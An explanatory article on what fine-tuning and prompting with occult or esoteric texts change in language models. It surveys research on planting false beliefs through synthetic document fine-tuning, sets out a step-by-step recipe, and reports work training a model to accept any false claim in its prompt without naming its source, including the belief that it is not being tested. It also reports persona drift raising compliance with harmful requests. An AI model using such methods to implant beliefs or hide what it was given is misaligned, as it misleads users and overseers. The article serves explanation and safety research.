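# Training a language model on esoteric or symbolic texts: what changes, and how far users can shape what it believes

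## What training changes in a language model, and what counts as a belief

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and anyone can download smaller ones and train them further. Some people train them on esoteric texts and expect this to change more than the model's vocabulary. They believe that a model trained on enough alchemy or Kabbalah will think differently and reach insights that ordinary training text would not have given it.

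Cabot-bot's *MysticMind* (2023) is a small example of training on esoteric texts. Its makers, who run Cabot, an open-source platform for divination and occult information, describe it as a model trained on "a vast corpus of esoteric, occult, and religious texts" that can "generate new knowledge and insights" in those fields. The description does not name the texts, report any measurements, compare the model before and after training, or offer any test that a supposed insight could fail. The public repository is 18.6 kilobytes, far too small to hold a vast corpus or a trained model, although both could be stored elsewhere.

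Other projects have the same gap. The published description of *Mistral Trismegistus 7B*, a downloadable model for people interested in the occult, has an empty field for test results. Source Library, a project that digitises and translates old books, wants to feed Hermetic and related works into AI systems and hopes to spark "a modern renaissance" in their study. The idea may still be true, but anyone judging it has to rely mostly on experiments that researchers ran for other purposes, with religious, pre-scientific, pseudoscientific or invented material.

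"Esoteric" writing covers many subjects. When Source Library launched, the Embassy of the Free Mind (2026) described the collection behind it as including alchemy, Kabbalah, Rosicrucianism, astrology, natural philosophy and the Hermetica, which are writings ascribed to the legendary sage Hermes Trismegistus. Much of this literature depends on systems of correspondences, which link each planet to a metal, a day of the week, a part of the body and so on. "Symbolic" material also includes strings of signs, such as sigils, number codes and invented alphabets. These differences matter for training because a prose treatise makes claims that a model could come to repeat, while a table of correspondences supplies associations and a bare string of signs may contain no claim.

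### Weights, context and the stages of training

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into predictions. The "7B" in Mistral Trismegistus 7B means it has roughly seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The context is the text the model is given when it answers, such as instructions, the conversation so far, files, saved memories and search results. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), explains that a prompt changes the context and the resulting activity in the network but does not update the weights. Someone who says they "fed the *Corpus Hermeticum* to a model" may therefore have added it to the context by pasting it into a chat, or changed the weights by training the model on it.

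Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, most of it from the web. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. The developer trains it first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of answers in which someone, usually a person, has marked the better one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Jurafsky and Martin write that, in the simplest version, training continues as if the new texts came at the end of the pretraining data. A hobbyist who trains a model on grimoires is almost always fine-tuning one that other people's text has already shaped.

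Pretraining and simple fine-tuning use the same measure of error. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The loss at that position is

loss = −log *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model gave that word a probability of 0.001. The loss is then 6.9. If the model gave it 0.9, the loss is only 0.105. Training averages these losses over a stretch of text, works out for each weight which direction would lower the average, and moves the weight a small step that way.

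Surprising text therefore pushes the weights harder, though not in proportion to the loss. The loss for the surprising word is about 66 times the loss for the expected one. But the push on the correct word's score at the model's output is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is only about ten times as large for the surprising word (0.999 versus 0.1).

Training changes a model more when the model predicts the text poorly, and a text that looks very strange to a person may be easy for a model to predict. A model that saw alchemical texts in pretraining may already give "Saturn" a high probability at the end of "Alchemists assigned lead to Saturn," so training on that sentence would change the model very little. If somebody invents a system in which lead belongs to Venus, "Venus" in the same position produces a large loss and a larger change to the model. The loss formula has no term for truth. It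 depends only on how well the model predicts a sentence, whether the sentence comes from a chemistry textbook or a spell book.

Training on surprising text can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes training a model on single outlandish passages and then asking it about other things. After one passage in which the key word was "vermilion", the model gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand, replacing answers it had previously given with high confidence. Of the measurements taken before training, the probability of the key word most reliably predicted this spillover. The less likely the word had been, the more it spread. The passages were not occult, but esoteric prose often attaches unlikely words to familiar things, so a similar effect is plausible there. Somebody hoping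 for visionary speech might be impressed by an answer like "vermilion" for the colour of sand, but the model has not learned anything about sand.

### What the model has usually read already

Large models have normally been trained on religious and occult writing before anyone fine-tunes them. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics. Religion, a category that includes spirituality, made up 4.8 percent, or nearly ten billion tokens. The category does not separate occult writing from sermons and parish newsletters, so the occult share is unknown. Religious text can dominate the data for smaller languages. In 70 percent of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2* (2025), a web collection, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible.

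Ordinary chatbots can produce text that reflects this reading. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) examined two long exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose commercial model. With some coaxing, it spoke as Maitreya, the future Buddha, and promised a "Pure Land on Earth". They traced its imagery to the sacred texts of established religions, the writings of newer religious movements, science fiction, niche academic work and posts in online communities. A user who did not know those sources could easily have taken much of it for revelation.

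Pretraining does not cover every text. Source Library says that no training corpus contains its material at the same scale and quality, and that it has translated more than 5,700 books into English for the first time. The project has an interest in making this claim because it sells training licences. Still, a Latin treatise that nobody had transcribed could not have been in a model's training data, though its main doctrines may have reached the web through later summaries.

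When a model has already learned some material in pretraining, fine-tuning often makes that material more likely to appear instead of adding it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises a dominant view among researchers that fine-tuning on example answers mainly draws out abilities from pretraining. Evidence for this view includes findings that about a thousand examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, and that the resulting changes mostly affect words that carry style. The description of Mistral Trismegistus, for example, labels the model's training data as synthetic and lists GPT-4 among its tags, which suggests that the data came from a general-purpose model that had already learned about the occult in its own training.

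Facts show a similar pattern. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested how models learn to match medical terms with their code numbers, taken from a standard catalogue of the signs of disease. The best predictor of how fast a model learned a pair was whether it already knew the pair, even too weakly to show it reliably in its normal answers. Fine-tuning worked less well on terms that were almost absent from pretraining text. Under the loss formula, unfamiliar text produces larger updates, but an unfamiliar word also starts from a lower probability, and the model has no existing association to strengthen. A table of correspondences has much the same form as a list of codes. By analogy, fine-tuning should bring out a famous table that the model already partly knows faster than it can teach a private one.

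Fine-tuning can do more than bring out what is already in a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of machine-written documents that all treated a false claim as true. Afterwards, the model often used the claim in other tasks and defended it. It did so less reliably with claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, such as a different law of gravity. Many esoteric doctrines contradict basic science just as plainly, which is a reason to expect them to be harder to implant too.

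### Four kinds of change

People who report that a model "changed" after esoteric training may have seen any of four things. The model may recall more facts about a doctrine, and answer "lead" when asked which metal the alchemists gave to Saturn, as a historian of science would. It may write in the doctrine's style, and explain tomorrow's rain like a Renaissance magus while getting the meteorology right. It may assert the doctrine, and answer yes when someone who has not mentioned astrology asks whether Saturn affects lead. Or it may act on the doctrine, and add a rule that lead is to be cast only on Saturdays when asked to write scheduling software for a foundry.

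Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. An answer's frame (its vocabulary and kind of explanation) can vary separately from its stance (what it asserts to be true). For example, a model can describe the heavens as nested crystal spheres while making clear that the spheres don't exist. Most of the features Cabot-bot advertises for MysticMind, such as answering occult questions and interpreting symbols when given "occult-focused prompts", require knowledge and style. A prompt about the occult is also a poor test for anything more, because almost any capable model will answer it in occult terms. The foundry question is more informative because it gives a model no reason to bring up astrology.

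### Belief, and the objection from role-play

Philosophers dispute whether a machine can believe anything. For practical purposes, it is enough to say that a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and acts on it across many settings. This behavioural definition leaves open whether the model has inner experience. Slocum and colleagues use a similar definition but also require the claim to resemble genuine knowledge in how the network represents it.

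A definition like this is only useful if models behave consistently enough to meet it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per area, they gave a model 16 differently framed requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief in each case, then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse.

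These were judgements about uncertain cases, so the result applies only partly to doctrines. Still, it suggests that small models, which most hobbyists train, may lack steady beliefs on a subject both before and after training. If so, a single striking answer from such a model is weak evidence of anything.

The most common objection to attributing beliefs to a language model is that the model only plays a role. Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of a chatbot that discusses its own consciousness or spiritual matters as playing a character. On this account, a model fine-tuned on Hermetic texts would be playing a magus, and its declarations would be part of the role.

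The objection is a good one, and researchers can test it. Unlike a believer, an actor drops the part when someone earnestly asks whether it is true, or when a task has nothing to do with the play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a model to speak as historical characters such as Darwin, using 300 in-character answers for each. After training, the model answered in character 98 percent of the time when asked who it was. The researchers then had it state claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. When they replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model stood by the false claims only 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew the claim while still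 talking like the character.

So the objection fits this kind of training well, but not every kind. Sturgeon and colleagues also used a deeper method. They first trained the model to prefer answers that follow a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. After this training, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time. It also reasoned from them in 70 percent of follow-up questions, compared with 35 percent after the lighter training.

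These numbers should be read against the 65 percent figure for true claims. A model that gives up about a third of its true statements when someone mentions unnamed experts is partly just being agreeable, so a retraction does not prove that there was no belief. A test of an occult model needs the same comparison with true claims. The method also does not settle the philosophical question. If a model played the magus under every challenge and in every task, its behaviour could no longer show whether it was acting or believing, though the practical result, such as the foundry casting its lead on Saturdays, would be the same either way.

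## What a conversation, a saved memory or an uploaded file changes

Most people who try to teach a chatbot an esoteric system explain it in a chat, describe it in the settings or upload a book. These methods add text to the model's context but don't train the model, so its weights stay the same. The answers can still change a great deal, which makes it easy to think the model itself has changed.

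### What the model receives

The model behind a chatbot retains nothing from a conversation between messages. As Shanahan and Singler explain, the program around the model resends the whole conversation, with the speakers labelled, every time the user writes. The model computes its reply one word at a time and then does nothing until the next message arrives. If it writes after a two-hour pause that it has been meditating on the user's teachings, that statement cannot describe something that happened during the pause.

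The other routes add text to this script. Custom instructions are a note from the user that the application inserts into each new chat. Saved memory works similarly, but the application writes the notes. It might record that a user practises planetary magic, then include that line months later in a chat about gardening. When a user uploads a file, the application extracts the text. It may pass all of a short file to the model, but it often searches a long one for passages that resemble the question and passes on only those. Someone who uploads a 600-page grimoire and asks about Saturn may get an answer based on a few pages of it.

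Products differ in the details, but the usual pattern is this:

| Route | What the model receives | How long the effect lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The conversation so far | Until the user starts a new chat | That chat only |
| Custom instructions | A note the user wrote | Until the user edits or deletes it | The user's new chats |
| Saved memory | Notes or excerpts from earlier chats | Until the user or the application removes them | The user's later chats |
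| Uploaded file | The text, or passages that match the question | While the file stays attached | That chat, or everyone who shares the project |

Strangers who use the same chatbot notice nothing, because their contexts do not contain the text. (A company may later train on its users' chats, but that is a separate and much slower process.)

Saved memory is the most confusing route. When Shanahan held his conversations with Claude in March 2024, nothing could pass from one chat to another. Now a mystical character can seem to survive into a new chat because the application has put a description of it back into the context. To check, a user can ask the same question in a new chat with memory and custom instructions switched off. If the doctrine no longer appears, it came from the context.

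### A false claim in the prompt

A model can use a claim from its context without believing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured this difference in ordinary models as a first step toward building one that would believe any claim placed in its prompt. Safety researchers sometimes need to see how a model behaves when it holds a false belief, such as that nobody is testing it.

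Most of their tests used Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model. They put a false claim in a labelled field in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation. One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Then they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim, such as planning a trip to Canada's capital with its climate and altitude in mind. They counted an answer as belief only if it followed the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning before it mentioned the prompt as the source. This is stricter than an ordinary belief rate, which would include every answer that agreed with the claim.

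In a test with 80 claims, the ordinary model went along with the claim in 30 percent of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8 percent.

The researchers also challenged the model by asking what it knew about the claim and whether the claim was accurate, then objecting twice, the second time saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. The ordinary model asserted the claim at the start and still held it at the end in 0.6 percent of conversations, or about two out of 320. The rest include conversations where it rejected the claim straight away and ones where it gave in.

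Sutradhar and Roger then looked for signs of disbelief inside the network. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, which are temporary numbers, unlike the weights. A Jacobian lens translates these activations into the words they point towards. The researchers counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Signs of disbelief appeared before the user had asked anything. Just after the ordinary model had read a false claim, the average count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 after a true claim.

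Special training removed most of this resistance. The researchers took 1,025 false claims and had other models write roughly 500 documents about each, including news articles and textbook passages, that assumed the claim was true. They fine-tuned the model on these documents with the matching claim in the labelled field. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model learned to predict text from a world where the claim in the field was true. They also mixed in documents about true claims, and ordinary questions where the field was missing, empty or irrelevant, so that the model would otherwise behave normally. In a second version, they added reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded outputs, and rewarded answers that followed the claim without mentioning where it came from.

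They tested both versions on claims that had not appeared in training. Under the same two objections, the first version held the false claim in 47 percent of conversations and the second in 55 percent. The first version's count of falsity words for false claims dropped to 0.013, almost the same as for true ones. Training on more claims also raised belief in unseen claims. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9 percent for the ordinary model, 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000.

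This method changes the weights, so a hobbyist could apply it to a downloadable model, but a person using a company's chatbot could not. The resulting model would be credulous, with no particular leaning toward alchemy, since it would probably also accept the opposite doctrine if someone put that in the field.

One reason for caution about the 55 percent figure is that the reward discouraged any mention of the source, and the researchers' main measure of belief also depended on the model not mentioning it. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more than before. The lens readings are indirect evidence against this. The method also worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which followed the claims about 90 percent of the time but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of answers.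 Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were generally the hardest to implant, so doctrines about planets acting on metals may be hard to implant too. The claims covered 31 subjects, including religion and mythology, but the researchers broke down the results by type of claim, not by subject.

### Opinions move more easily than facts

The ordinary model's results suggest that if someone writes "Saturn governs lead" in their custom instructions, the model will use the idea when it seems wanted and drop it when challenged. But models can be much less steady on questions of opinion. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 political issues, such as gun control and abortion. Each model then read up to 80,000 words of political writing, without being asked to agree with it, and answered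 again.

The share of answers that switched sides ranged from 6.7 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2 percent for Grok 4, with GPT-5 at 13.5 percent. Some of this could be noise, because models do not always give the same answer twice. But the models' stated views consistently moved towards the politics of what they had read, which suggests that much of it was not. With conservative books, the shift was generally larger when the models read more.

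Argument had a stronger effect than reading. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and questionable requests, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions. When the other model focused on giving relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 percent in the first test and 27.2 percent in the second. A user who argues at length for astrology is doing something similar, although the persuader in these experiments was always another model.

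The models' behavior changed too, but not at the same rate as their stated opinions. Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a political position. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro switched 13.0 percent of its stated opinions but 25.6 percent of its choices. During persuasion, stated opinions changed in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Asking a model for its opinion can therefore miss part of the effect.

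Geng and colleagues also tested whether a text's specific arguments were shifting the models' answers. They replaced the sentences closest in meaning to each political topic with a note that the content had been redacted, which should have reduced the shift if those arguments were responsible. With three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4's answers shifted in 90 percent of cases, both with the full texts and with 200 sentences redacted. DeepSeek-V3.1's figure fell from 16.7 to 6.7 percent. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing has more influence than its specific arguments. The evidence is thin, since the experiment covered only these texts and three progressive ones, or sixty combinations of text and topic for each model. But if the conclusion is right, a Hermetic treatise could shift a model's answers on subjects that the treatise never discusses.

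The model has already learned the capital of Canada, but a question about gun control has no agreed answer. By the same reasoning, esoteric reading should affect answers to "Is nature alive?" more than answers to "Does lead respond to Saturn?" This is a guess, because Geng and colleagues did not use esoteric texts. They measured the shifts immediately after the reading or debate, so it is unknown whether the effect fades when the conversation changes topic. They also did not test the saved-memory features of commercial chatbots.

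### Asking for a fusion of chemistry and tarot

A chatbot will also produce esoteric theory for a user who supplies no esoteric text. Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, sent six models a short request for help combining the periodic table and tarot divination into a scientific prediction method. A control request mentioned the same two subjects but asked only how they were alike and different. Each model answered the combining request three times, in separate chats. OpenAI's o3 graded each answer five times on a scale from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation).

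The averages for the fusion request were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.07 |
| o3 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 5.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.87 |
| DeepSeek | 7.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.20 |

The five models Sato tested scored between 2.4 and 3.4 on the control request. They scored between 2.0 and 2.7 on a third request, which combined mathematical tilings with traditional crafts, so bringing together distant subjects was not enough to cause the problem. Asking for a scientific method where no scientific connection exists raised the scores.

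Most of the sample answers marked their speculation, but some did so more prominently than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer had a warning near the start that science cannot test how tarot is supposed to work and that any fusion of the two would be closer to art or philosophy, followed by many correspondences offered as possibilities. DeepSeek-R1's answer matched hydrogen with The Magician and included a proposal to use machine learning to find correlations between cards and chemical data. The caveat that tarot should be an aid to creativity and not a literal predictor came later. GPT-4o's answer contained praise for the idea and, as a sample principle, the claim that each element is a cosmic force acting on human destiny, with no comparable warning. The placement matters because a user who copies only the table of correspondences loses the caveats.

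The scores are less trustworthy than the samples. Each model's fifteen gradings cover only three answers. GPT-4o's three answers averaged 7.0, 6.6 and 3.0, so one more answer could have changed its overall score considerably. The grader was also one of the models under test, and it made mistakes. It marked DeepSeek down for linking a tarot card to aqua regia, partly on the grounds that this acid was discovered long after tarot's imagery was fixed, but European alchemists were describing aqua regia before tarot cards existed. The scale also does not separate false statements from invention that the user asked for. Sato's request practically required the models to make something up, so complying with it shows that a model can follow the request and is not evidence that it believes in tarot.

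### Why mystical conversations look like conversion

Hours of increasingly ecstatic conversation are harder to dismiss than a single odd answer, because the model seems to be undergoing something. Shanahan and Singler's two transcripts, about 43,000 and 14,000 words long, show how much of this came from the user. Shanahan asked Claude to incarnate Maitreya, and it kept the name. He urged it to be "adventurous" and to "go deeper". Claude whispered when he opened a message with a whisper and stopped when he left the whisper out. After he suggested a cup of tea, Claude described sipping it between remarks. Claude did not introduce an imaginary object of its own in either conversation.

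The imagery mixed Gnostic archons, Theosophy's Akashic archives, Kali and the alchemists' snake that swallows its own tail. Some of it was garbled quotation, including a chant that misquoted a passage from the occultist Aleister Crowley's Gnostic Mass. A reader who did not know the original could have mistaken the errors for originality. When Shanahan addressed the model out of character, it wrote that it felt as if it had been "through a crucible", but also called the exchange "a mythic roleplay".

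A model can also drift toward spiritual themes without a human coaxing it. For its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The model also turned to these spiritual themes within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, some of them harmful.

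Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to reach from many different starting points, and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began. Later models may show less spiritual behaviour. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists a reduction compared with two earlier models.

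*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers had three downloadable models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each. The roles differed mainly along one direction, with assistant-like characters such as evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, prophets and ghosts at the other. The models' normal manner was close to the assistant end. The researchers then altered the activations directly to push the models away from that end. A small push made the models more willing to take on another identity. Under a strong push, two of the three began writing mystical, poetic prose, although nobody had asked for it or trained them on esoteric texts.

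Some of this pattern comes from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed two models that had only been pretrained towards the assistant end, their self-descriptions included a spiritual or religious purpose much less often. Post-training seems to build the assistant from helpful human characters already in the model, and the mystical characters remain available.

Ordinary conversation can produce the same movement. The researchers had other models play users in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI moved them away from it. Messages that moved them away included demands for the model to describe its experience, emotional disclosures and requests for a particular voice, such as one that "hints at spiritualism". Models further from the assistant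 end were also more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next message. Compliance depended on the role as well, since a model playing a demon complied more often than one playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

The latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the change from the model's previous reply. This may also help explain how the two Claude copies behaved. Each one's latest message came from the other, so once both had turned mystical, nothing in the conversation pulled them back. A user who is moved by a reply and answers in the same spirit creates a similar loop.

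A loop like this should be easy to break. If a model's manner depends mostly on the last message, asking it to debug a spreadsheet should make it respond like an ordinary assistant again, even after hours of prophecy.

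## Preparing the texts: which wording makes a claim stick

The effects of fine-tuning outlast the conversation, but whether a model comes to assert a doctrine depends heavily on how the training texts present it. Researchers have studied this mostly with invented claims about baking, sport, physics and recent news, so we can only infer that their results apply to esoteric texts.

### From one claim to thousands of documents

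The best-tested method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents. Slocum and colleagues used it to implant false claims, with a close variant of the recipe in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025).

Preparation starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description supplies background, evidence and consequences so that the documents will agree with each other. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. If the description doesn't say whether the Earth's year changes length in that world or something keeps it the same, different documents will give different answers.

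One of their descriptions comes fairly close to esoteric material. It claims that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The description names a discoverer, Dr. Elena Marconi, and cites a study of 14 million trades, brain scans that reveal the mechanism and a hedge fund that improved its predictions. All of this is invented. The description also says that trading firms use the patterns "not for mystical reasons" but because human traders create them, which makes something close to numerology read like ordinary behavioural science. After training, the researchers asked the model to fix an underperforming trading program, and the model built the theory into its plan and cited Marconi's research.

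Next, a language model condenses the description into a few key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It turns each type into specific ideas, then writes several documents for each idea. For the doctrine that Saturn governs lead, the types might include foundry manuals, school worksheets and insurance reports. One idea for an insurance report might be a claim over a roof made from lead cast on the wrong day.

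Finally, the language model criticises and rewrites each document, removing contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Wang and colleagues first reported that this revision greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the world description, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped less. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helped, while a second made no difference or slightly reduced belief.

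Text generated on this scale can have faults that nobody notices without reading it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a set of working notes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends starting with about five documents, reading them and correcting the description before producing more. At one point the team's data contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. The team then added an "anti-universe" to the instructions, which is a list of names, phrases and ideas to avoid. Anyone generating occult documents should probably check that they don't all mention the same ancient manuscript.

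Users can also estimate in advance which claims a model is likely to adopt. Before training the model on false claims, Slocum and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option, and recorded the probability it gave the false one. Across 24 false claims, that probability accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation in how well training worked on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well. Someone with forty doctrines could use the first method to rank them before writing any documents.

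### Why one book is a poor substitute

A person with a treasured grimoire may prefer to train a model on the book itself or on a list of its doctrines. The closest evidence comes from a test by Slocum and colleagues, who kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the world description.

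Varying the training documents made a large difference when a question involved the claim only indirectly, but little when the researchers asked about the claim directly. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and an indirect question asked for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models trained on varied documents were much more likely to use the false temperature in answers like this. By analogy, a model trained on many restatements of "Saturn governs lead" might repeat the doctrine when asked but not apply it when writing the foundry's schedule.

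Synthetic documents also worked better than plain explanatory passages about the same claim, even when the researchers matched the amount of text. But Wang and colleagues found that real news reports were about as effective as synthetic documents at teaching a model about events it had not yet learned about. A book's weakness therefore probably comes from having one voice and one genre, and from mentioning the doctrine in a narrow range of situations, rather than from having a human author.

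In another test, Slocum and colleagues started with flawed documents that contradicted the world description, supported the claim vaguely and were obviously machine-written. They asked Claude to fix different faults in different versions. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly both substantially raised the trained model's belief in the claim. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

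Collections of esoteric texts do badly on both qualities that mattered. Esoteric writers disagree with each other. The French occultist Éliphas Lévi matched the Hebrew letter aleph with the Magician in the tarot, while the Hermetic Order of the Golden Dawn matched it with the Fool. Many alchemists also wrote obscurely on purpose, hiding their substances behind names such as "the green lion". A model trained on the raw texts might easily pick up their style without learning a settled doctrine. Someone who wants the model to assert a doctrine would have to choose one system and state it plainly. A historian would want to keep the disagreements, because the model should know about them.

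Stating a claim plainly does not mean using simple words. When Slocum and colleagues had Claude replace technical language in the documents with everyday language, belief fell somewhat on some tests. The drop was clearest on a test that showed the model full accounts of the true and false versions, both in technical language, and asked which was right. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the change in vocabulary may not have caused the drop.

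Documents can also be too far from the task in subject matter. The Apollo Research team found that models sometimes recalled a claim when asked but did not use it when doing a task. In some experiments, recall improved a lot when the documents described situations similar to the test. A general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect a coding task, but a document about how that rule applies in the programming language used for the task might. The team suspects that this matters mostly for smaller models, which most hobbyists train. For the foundry, this would mean writing about casting schedules as well as the nature of Saturn.

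Slocum and colleagues had about as much success with synthetic chats between a user and an assistant as with documents, provided they trained the model on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, produced less belief. A hobbyist who turns a treatise into questions and answers and keeps the software's default settings may therefore get a weaker effect.

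### Whether a trusted source teaches more

Slocum and colleagues found that models believed claims equally well whether the documents credited them to famous real people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. They tested this by rewriting their finished documents in each of the three ways.

Signs of fakery did not seem to matter much either. The researchers showed the original model 40 training documents for each claim and asked how machine-generated they looked. For most claims, it rated them as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents explicitly labelled as synthetic. Training on them still changed the model's beliefs. Attributing a doctrine to Hermes Trismegistus or a physics professor would probably achieve little.

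Earlier work suggested the opposite. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to treat one kind of text as more reliable than another. They replaced the names of famous people with nonsense names, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions, which linked each nonsense name to a person, and separate questions and answers that used those names. Every definition carried one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did.

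The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new nonsense names, without any questions or answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in this second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently; it had learned in the first stage to learn more from texts with the reliable tag.

The effect was small but consistent, and it grew with model size. It also depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. A tag that predicted nothing had no effect, but when the tag was right 95 percent of the time, the model relied on it more than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind a nonsense name, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

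Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the idea with Wikipedia and the message board 4chan, but they trained only on artificial data with random tags, which they list as a limitation. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to trust a label, but not that ordinary models already trust respectable-looking prose.

People disagree about how much weight to give each finding. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post about developers adding synthetic stories of good AI behaviour to pretraining, cites the tag experiment to argue that models will learn to treat machine-written documents differently from real ones. A commenter replied that the newer work by Slocum and colleagues had found little or no effect of source reliability. The post's author answered that the scales were too different to compare. Pretraining of this kind used about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, while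 Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million and the tag experiment, by the author's estimate, about two million.

The objection about scale is fair, but the two experiments may not conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used one tag for answers that checked out and another for answers that didn't, so their model could learn from the contrast. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, every document in a set supported the same claim and had the same kind of source, so the model had no such contrast to learn from. Any preference for prestigious sources would have had to come from its earlier training, and it was too weak to show up. If this explanation is right, a label could gain influence by first appearing on many statements that the rest of the training data confirmed. For example, someone could put "from the Emerald Archive" on thousands of accurate passages about metals, then on the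 doctrines. Nobody seems to have tried this with esoteric texts.

The tag experiment also showed that word order matters, which is a problem for tables of correspondences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried every order of tag, nonsense name and person, and models did very poorly when the nonsense name came after the person. This fits a weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A table that always runs from planet to metal could teach a model to answer "lead" when asked for Saturn's metal, but not "Saturn" when asked which planet governs lead. Writing each pair in both directions is the simple remedy.

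### Warnings that training ignores

A warning at the top of each text may not be enough to keep a model from believing a doctrine it is trained on. Slocum and colleagues tested such warnings with their false claims. One notice said the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also listed the false parts. The notices reduced belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the notices and identified the documents as false.

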